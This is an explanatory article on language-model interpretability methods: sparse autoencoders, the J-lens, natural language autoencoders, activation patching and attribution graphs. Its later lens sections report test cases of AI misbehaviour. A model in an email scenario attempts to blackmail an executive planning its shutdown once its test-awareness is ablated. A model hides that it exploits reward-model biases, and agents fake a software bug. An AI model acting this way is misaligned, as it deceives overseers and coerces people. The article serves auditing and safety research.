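Adding features reduces the error, but apparently not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 SAEs that predicts the error from the number of features and the number active at once. With 128 active, it predicts an unexplained share of about 23% for 16 million features and about 18% for an unlimited number. The 18% figure is an extrapolation, but the formula fit substantially better with a nonzero floor on the error than without one. They suggest that the activations may contain noise,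 or structure that a sparse sum of directions doesn't capture. They also found that larger language models require larger SAEs to reach the same error.

In experiments, researchers often add the missing part, $x - \hat{x}$, back to the reconstruction so that they can study individual features while the model behaves normally. However, part of the computation then passes through a vector nobody has interpreted.

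### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE found the features that a model really uses, training it twice should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between the two features was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B.

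Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87, but its nearest match in another SAE was unrelated. So a model may have a concept even if an SAE has no feature for it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the problem with 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar decoder direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE:

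| Type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older design, which suffers from shrinkage, is the most consistent but the least accurate. Even with longer training, about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

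The unstable features matter less than their number suggests. Because they are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did much more damage. Word fragments were also mentioned in 39% of the labels for unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

SAE features that change from run to run still span much the same part of activation space together, so they are not just noise. Each run may find different axes for the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such cases researchers can trust the region that the features span more than any single feature.

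It may also be possible to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across runs and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as a normal SAE and was more stable, but this approach requires training several SAEs first.

### Splitting and absorption

Making the dictionary larger can also split a general feature from a smaller dictionary into several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a lower-case "l". This is fairly harmless because a researcher can find both features and combine them, but it means the number of features in an SAE is a poor measure of the number of concepts in the model. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann,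 Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that when a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's features represented new concepts.

Feature absorption is worse because it is hard to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short" and a linear probe could recover the word's first letter from the activations. A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead.

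Ablating this second feature made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". The feature's direction had a small component along the probe's "starts with S" direction, and with that component removed, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature therefore represented the initial S for this word in place of the first feature.

This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, and the word "short" activates both at strength 1. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs the activation perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. If its "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation perfectly at strength 1.41, with a penalty of only 1.41λ.

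Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented features in perpendicular directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. This is a serious problem for the method because the SAE got the features wrong even though they were sparse and linear and the space had enough dimensions for all of them. The researchers also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features.

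The danger for safety work is a feature that seems to represent deception but doesn't activate for some kinds of it. An auditor could examine the feature's strongest activations, find deception every time, and never learn which kinds a more specific feature had absorbed.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. They trained one with 65,536 features that has to rebuild each activation five times, using only the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors:

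$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features. The small sets have to cover everything with few features, so they tend to learn general ones. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and "short" comes later, then the smallest set has to represent the word "short" without its special feature. Switching off "starts with S" on that word would raise the error, so there is much less to gain from absorption.

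On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It also needed one feature per first letter on average, while BatchTopK used three. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. BatchTopK would therefore have looked slightly better on explained variance, the usual reconstruction measure, despite having far more absorption.

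*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder learns the same features from one training run to the next.

### Learning features from groups of neurons

SAEs are not the only way to learn features without labels. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, built them out of an MLP layer's own neurons, using a method called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They put the neuron activations for many tokens into a table $A$, with one column per token, and looked for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

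$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a weighted group of neurons. Each column of $Y$ gives the strength of every feature on one token. The values in $Y$ can't be negative, so the method can only rebuild a token's activations by adding features. The algorithm improves $Z$ and $Y$ in turn and keeps only the largest weights in each feature so that the groups stay small.

For example, suppose one neuron responds to any day of the week, a second to Monday and a third to Tuesday. A Monday feature could then be (1, 1, 0) and a Tuesday feature (1, 0, 1). If the three neurons have activations (3, 1, 2) on some token, the method can rebuild them as one part Monday and two parts Tuesday.

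Shafran and colleagues found a real example of this in GPT-2 Large. The weekday features shared a core group of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core group raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised the logit of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered those of the other six days. Shafran and colleagues suggest that when an SAE splits a general feature into specific ones, the split may partly reflect how the model builds specific concepts from shared neurons, in which case splitting would not always be a fault of the SAE.

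They also compared 100 of their neuron groups with 100 randomly chosen features from public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Both detected the concepts in their labels about equally well. The neuron groups were better at steering, measured by whether the model wrote about a concept while staying fluent, and often matched or beat directions the researchers had computed from labelled examples.

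The method also makes features easier to trace, because $Z$ shows which neurons form each feature and $Y$ shows which tokens it came from. But Shafran and colleagues tested it with fewer than 500 features, whereas the largest SAEs have millions. Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons at large scale are still limited, so nobody knows whether the method's advantage in steering would hold at that scale.

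## Translating activations into words

A sparse autoencoder finds directions that someone then has to interpret. Other methods turn an activation directly into words. The simplest applies the step that normally produces the model's output to the activation.

### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the step that turns the final residual stream vector into logits and applies it to a vector from a middle layer:

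$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream vector at layer $\ell$, norm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step, and each row of $W_U$ is one token's vector. The result is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, tries this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers examined, the top tokens include "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

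The logit lens fails in early layers because they store concepts along different directions from the ones the output step reads. Suppose an early layer stores "spider" along (1, 0), the output step reads it along (0, 1), and a later layer adds the vector's first number to its second. If the early vector is (2, 0), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0, even though the vector contains the concept. The later layer turns the vector into (2, 2), which raises the score to 2.

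### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for what the later layers do. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic in July 2026. For each layer, they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

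The derivative in brackets is a table called a Jacobian. Row $i$, column $j$ gives the rate at which the $i$th number in the final stream vector changes when the $j$th number in the current one moves slightly. The change happens at token $t$, and its effect is measured at the same token or a later one, $t'$, so the table includes effects that attention carries forward. The researchers average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which gives one square matrix per layer. The readout is

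$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

In the toy example, $J$ has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). $J$ turns (2, 0) into (2, 2), so "spider" gets its score of 2 at the early layer. If $J$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens detects the spider.

Averaging over prompts separates the concept a direction represents from how the model uses that concept in any one prompt. Suppose that strengthening some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.2 in typical text. In one prompt out of a thousand, a question about legs, it also raises the logit of "8" by 3. The average effect is 0.2 on "spider" and only 0.003 on "8", so the lens associates the direction with spiders. Averaging makes the lens less accurate on individual prompts, because a fixed matrix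 can only approximate layers whose effect depends on the context.

An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a map for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction. On a question that led from Mars to its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of prompts, each with a known unspoken concept that the model had to work out. The J-lens recovered the concept best on all six sets, although it was the worst of the three methods at predicting the next token. It beat the other lenses with as few as ten prompts.

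### The J-space

Each token's lens vector is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. Shone and Dunlap used these vectors to interpret what neurons add to the stream. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors may be able to produce any activation. We therefore learn little about an activation from describing it as a combination of lens vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that can be produced by adding positive amounts of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

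They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, that was typically around the point where adding another lens vector improved the reconstruction less than adding a random direction would. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the residual stream carries lies outside them.

Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After a list containing only "shark", the readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

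The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they just predict the next token, so most of the experiments focus on layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model.

### Swapping one concept for another

A concept in the readout might play no part in the answer, just as a probe can find information that a network ignores. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swap concepts, such as "spider" and "ant". They calculate how much of each concept's vector an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. An activation with 3 units of spider and 0.2 of ant would then have 0.2 of spider and 3 of ant.

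Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8, but after the swap it answers 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping in a random alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the "spider" vector simply contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

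The researchers also tested whether any direction for the concept would work equally well, inside the J-space or not. They built a vector for each unspoken concept without the lens, from differences between mean activations, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and this fell to 6% when they held the J-space part at its normal value so that later layers could not write the new concept into it. This is the best evidence that the lens finds representations the model relies on.

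The same representation can also serve several purposes. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers for capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across 16 types of question, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the right new answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps failed more often when the original concept had been weak in the readout, and they worked especially badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens vectors for number words may not match its representation of them.

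### What the J-space is not needed for

Some tasks do not depend on the J-space even when the relevant concept is in it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in an unnamed language and swapped that language for another. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
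| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the readout during all four tasks. For other tasks, the information enters the J-space only when the model is asked for it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, it had to track the length of each line, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

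A broader test removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each token, across a range of layers. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero, but barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. Performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Ablation harmed performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

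Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks the model can still do after the ablation as automatic, and the others as flexible reasoning. But many of the tasks it fails also require it to produce its own words, which the ablation may hinder because it removes directions that promote words. The researchers reduced this effect by leaving the ten most likely next tokens out of the ablation, but words needed slightly later in an answer could still have been affected. The swaps are better evidence about reasoning because researchers can predict the particular wrong answer each one should produce.

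### Concepts that do not reach the output

The J-lens can also reveal concepts that a model does not mention. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the readout included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When researchers ablated the lens vectors for words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The model still refused to blackmail the executive in most runs, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

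Another model had learned in training to exploit supposed biases in the reward model, the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even on unrelated requests, such as multiplying 17 by 23. The logit lens showed neither word in this model, and neither appeared in the readouts of a comparison model without this training.

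If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, training it to give different answers when asked to reflect should also change its behaviour when nobody asks. To test this, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to respond to questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" with reflections on ethical principles. They then tested it on transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, without asking any such question. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. On a second benchmark, a similar ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

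### Limits of the lens

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solve this with the template lens, which averages the activations just before a model would write a given word and compares that average with the average for other words. It then adjusts for the covariance of the activations, much as Marks and Tegmark did with their truth direction. The template lens works about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But researchers have to choose the words in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the model's final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

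A readout also doesn't show how concepts fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to several. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether the noise in early layers comes from the model or from a failure of the lens. The most serious limit for safety is that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does, so a readout with no suspicious words doesn't show that a model is safe.

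Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a small, widely shared workspace from a theory of the brain that Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the discovery of the J-space a landmark and accept that its contents are available to many processes. But they point out that the brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers and can feed back only the text it writes. They also expect the brain to have specialised workspace neurons, while the J-space is a set of directions in units that also carry other information.

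Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether concepts enter the J-space all at once, as their theory predicts. In response, the Anthropic team gave a model blends of two country names. Early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the activation settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache treat this as support for their theory, though they consider it unclear whether the J-space's capacity limits resemble those of people. Their review is not fully independent, because their exchanges with the team shaped several of the experiments. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

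### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words leaves a lot of interpretation to the reader. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers had presented a method that writes whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models that both start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and describes it in text. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads the text and tries to rebuild the activation. As in a sparse autoencoder, the aim is a small reconstruction error:

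$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer $AV$, and $AR$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients can't pass back through a choice of words, so the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

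This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after the initial training and 60 to 80% after the full process.

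Most of the useful information in the descriptions seems to be in their ordinary meaning, rather than in a private code that the two models could have developed. Reconstruction became only slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French.

The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the rhyme changed to fit the edit, usually with "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn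 a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This is more convincing evidence than the rhyme experiment because the edit did not name the new answer.

The descriptions have been most useful for suggesting hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". These results led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

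AI agents with access to these descriptions could also work out why the reward-exploiting model misbehaved, without seeing its training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text did not reliably help the agents. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the supposed biases. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights and not from the activation.

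### Fluent but false descriptions

The verbalizer often invents details. For text about Korean historical records, it named a particular source that the text did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 version as 64% for claims about themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too inconsistent to be used to check individual claims.

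Researchers can check claims about the input against the input text, but the text can't confirm that a model suspects it is being tested or is trying to mislead a grader, which are the kinds of claims an auditor most wants to verify.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder's descriptions are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions for the initial training. After reinforcement learning, the autoencoder trained on these descriptions explained 68% of the variance, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were true. A normally trained autoencoder explained 70% of the variance, and 7.6% of its claims were true, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

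This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token explained 67% of the variance, so a description can get most of its score from one correct detail and be wrong about everything else. These results come from a small model and limited training data, and the Opus 4.6 version produces clearly more accurate descriptions. But that version explains less of the variance, about 61%, which is further evidence that the reconstruction score does not measure whether a description is true.

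One possible improvement is to stop the reconstructor from adapting to details the verbalizer makes up. Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens trains the reconstructor in advance to turn phrases into template vectors, then freezes it. A second model must find phrases whose vectors add up to the activation. In the email scenario, it produced "personal leverage over him", which is much clearer than a list of tokens. The researchers suspect that the oracle lens makes up less, but it explains only 31% of the variance, after adjusting for covariance.

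### Asking questions about an activation

Researchers who know what they want to find can train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. The training examples come from cases where the answer is known, for instance because the prompt was an instruction to discuss quantum mechanics.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into activation oracles with extra training. These oracles performed better than oracles trained from a model with no previous practice at reading activations. A simpler preparation, in which the model learned to reproduce the text before an activation, often worked just as well and took less compute.

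A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model suspects that the user is Russian might say yes because the question makes it plausible. A verbalizer that mentions Russian does so without that hint from a question. Rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked to explain a response about bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave a reason involving memorable brand names.

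## Tracing circuits by intervention

Researchers can describe an activation correctly without knowing what the network does with it. To find out, they change the activation and see what happens to the output. By repeating this for many parts of a network, they can work out which ones form the circuit that produces an answer.

### Ablation

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its activation with a value that carries no information about the input, then lets the rest of the network run as usual. The simplest replacement is zero, but the component may never take that value in normal use. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 5 on every text, and later layers depend on that value. Setting it to zero damages the model's answers on any task, so the neuron seems to matter for all of them. Setting it to its average changes almost nothing, which better reflects the fact that the neuron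 doesn't distinguish one prompt from another.

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything else, then ablate the circuit itself. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, score the two results as faithfulness $F$ and completeness $C$:

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

$P_{\text{full}}$ is the probability that the intact model gives its answer. $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with all MLP neurons outside the circuit set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with the circuit's own neurons set to zero. A perfect circuit has $F = 1$ and $C = 0$. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", their small model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They found a circuit of 11 neurons with $F = 0.95$ and $C = 0.2$, so the probability is about 0.93 with the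 circuit alone and 0.20 without it. The 11 neurons are therefore nearly sufficient for the answer but not entirely necessary. $F$ can exceed 1 if the neurons outside the circuit, on balance, lower the answer's probability.

### Activation patching

Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it contributes. Removing a component that handles grammar might lower the probability of "Austin" as much as removing one that represents Texas. Activation patching isolates a single fact by comparing two prompts that differ only in that fact:

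1. Run the model on "The capital of the state where Dallas is located is" and store its activations.
2. Run it on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each activation has a counterpart.
3. For each run, calculate $m$, the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento".
4. Run the Oakland prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored value from the Dallas run. Let the later layers compute their activations from the altered one, and calculate $m$ again.

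The restored share is the fraction of the original difference that this one activation brings back:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Oakland}}}{m_{\text{Dallas}} - m_{\text{Oakland}}}$$

Suppose $m$ is 4 on the Dallas prompt and −3 on the Oakland prompt, and patching raises the Oakland value to 2.6. The restored share is then 5.6/7, or 80%.

Researchers can patch the whole residual stream at one token and one layer, then repeat this for every combination. Patching the city's token before the first layer always restores 100%, because it turns one prompt into the other. So does patching the last token after the last layer, because the logits depend on nothing else. In between, the share restored falls at the city's token and rises at the last token, which shows the layers where attention moves the information.

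The pair of prompts determines which components patching can find. A component that detects the word "capital" has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it restores almost nothing, even though the answer depends on it. To find it, a researcher would need a different pair, such as a prompt that asks for the capital and another that asks for the governor.

The direction of copying also matters. Suppose that two attention heads carry the information about Texas to the last token:

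| Copy one head's activation | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| From the Dallas run into the Oakland run | Restores 100% | Restores 0% |
| From the Oakland run into the Dallas run | Removes 0% | Removes 100% |

A researcher who patched in only one direction would miss both heads in one of the two cases. For the same reason, the restored shares of different components don't have to add up to 100%.

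### The gradient shortcut

Exact patching requires a separate run for each activation. For the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and a prompt of ten tokens, that is about three million runs. Researchers can estimate all the results at once with a gradient, the same tool that training uses to adjust weights. The gradient gives the rate at which $m$ changes when an activation $a$ moves slightly, and multiplying it by the difference between the two runs gives an estimate of the effect of patching:

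$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Oakland}} \approx (a_{\text{Dallas}} - a_{\text{Oakland}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{Oakland}}$$

If a neuron's activation is 1 on the Oakland prompt and 3 on the Dallas prompt, and the gradient is 0.7, the estimated change in $m$ is 1.4, or 20% of the difference of 7. This method, called attribution patching, needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every activation.

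The estimate assumes that $m$ changes linearly. Suppose part of $m$ is $\text{ReLU}(a - 2)$, and $a$ is 0 on the Oakland prompt and 5 on the Dallas prompt. Patching in the Dallas value would raise $m$ by 3, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Researchers can reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs. At 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, which multiplied by the change of 5 in $a$ gives the correct answer of 3. The estimate is best for listing candidates, which researchers can then test by actually patching them.

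### Transcoders

Patching tests whichever parts a researcher has chosen, and the network's own parts may be poor choices. Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads can be polysemantic as well as neurons. Sparse autoencoders provide cleaner parts, but they rebuild a layer's activations without showing how the layer computed them. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and tries to predict its output:

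$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the MLP layer's input, $y$ is its output, and TopK works as it does in an SAE. Like a neuron, each feature has an input vector and an output vector, but there are usually far more features than neurons, and only a few features are active at once.

Korznikov and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on their model, whose MLP layers each have 8,192 neurons with only eight active per token. They gave both methods 8,192 features, also with eight active, and looked for the closest match to each neuron's output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The comparison gives the transcoder an advantage, because these MLP layers have the same mathematical form as a transcoder and ordinary ones do not. Even with that advantage, the transcoder's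 features were well short of a perfect match on average.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features contributed to one particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed the method on an 18-layer language model. They replaced the MLP layers with transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. They then added separate "error" terms for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, so that the output on the prompt stayed the same. They also held the attention patterns (how much each token attends to each other token) at their values from the original run.

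With the attention patterns fixed, the path from one feature to the next contains only multiplication and addition. The effect of feature $i$ on feature $j$ is

$$A_{i \to j} = a_i\,(e_j \cdot M d_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the first feature's activation, $d_i$ its output vector, $e_j$ the second feature's input vector, and $M$ the effect of the fixed attention heads in between. Features become the nodes of the graph, and these effects become the edges. The edges into an active feature add up to its activation, apart from a constant.

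Suppose a graph for the Dallas prompt has these edges:

| From | To "Texas" | To "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| "Texas" | | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | | 1.0 |
| Error | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.5 | 4.0 |

"Texas" supplies half of the activation of "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 80% of the activation of "Texas". So "Dallas" supplies 40% of the activation of "say Austin" through "Texas", and another 10% through the direct edge. The error supplies 15% directly and 10% through "Texas", so a quarter of the activation is unexplained.

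The full graph for a real prompt has far too many nodes to read. Researchers prune it by calculating each node's total influence on the output, over all paths, and keeping the most influential nodes and edges. They also group features with similar meanings, because a large dictionary may have several features for Texas.

Anthropic's companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found much the same structure for the real Dallas question. One path ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another ran from "capital" through "say a capital". A direct edge also ran from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to have combined two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

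The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test the graph on the original model. They did this when they swapped Texas for California and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap should have had little effect.

In the companion study, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are mostly successes, so they make the method look more successful than it would be on a prompt someone else chose.

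Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out a large part of the computation. The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last token, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". On a prompt that mentions two cities, choosing the right one might be the most interesting step. In principle, researchers can trace that step too. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, each of which is a sum of contributions from features, so the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features. With 100 active features at each of the two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs, so the result also needs heavy pruning.

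Researchers outside Anthropic can use and extend these methods. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software for open models, noting that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. By 2026, Neuronpedia hosted a tool that traces attention scores and replaces attention layers with sparse, more readable ones.

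### Splitting up the weights

A transcoder imitates an MLP layer with a different function, so it doesn't show which of the network's own weights do the work. This makes it hard to edit the weights precisely or to predict whether the explanation will hold for unfamiliar text. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore decompose the weights themselves. At the startup Goodfire and its partner organisations, they split each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder $\Delta$:

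$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece reads the input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations on features in superposition.

Any matrix can be split in many ways, for example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

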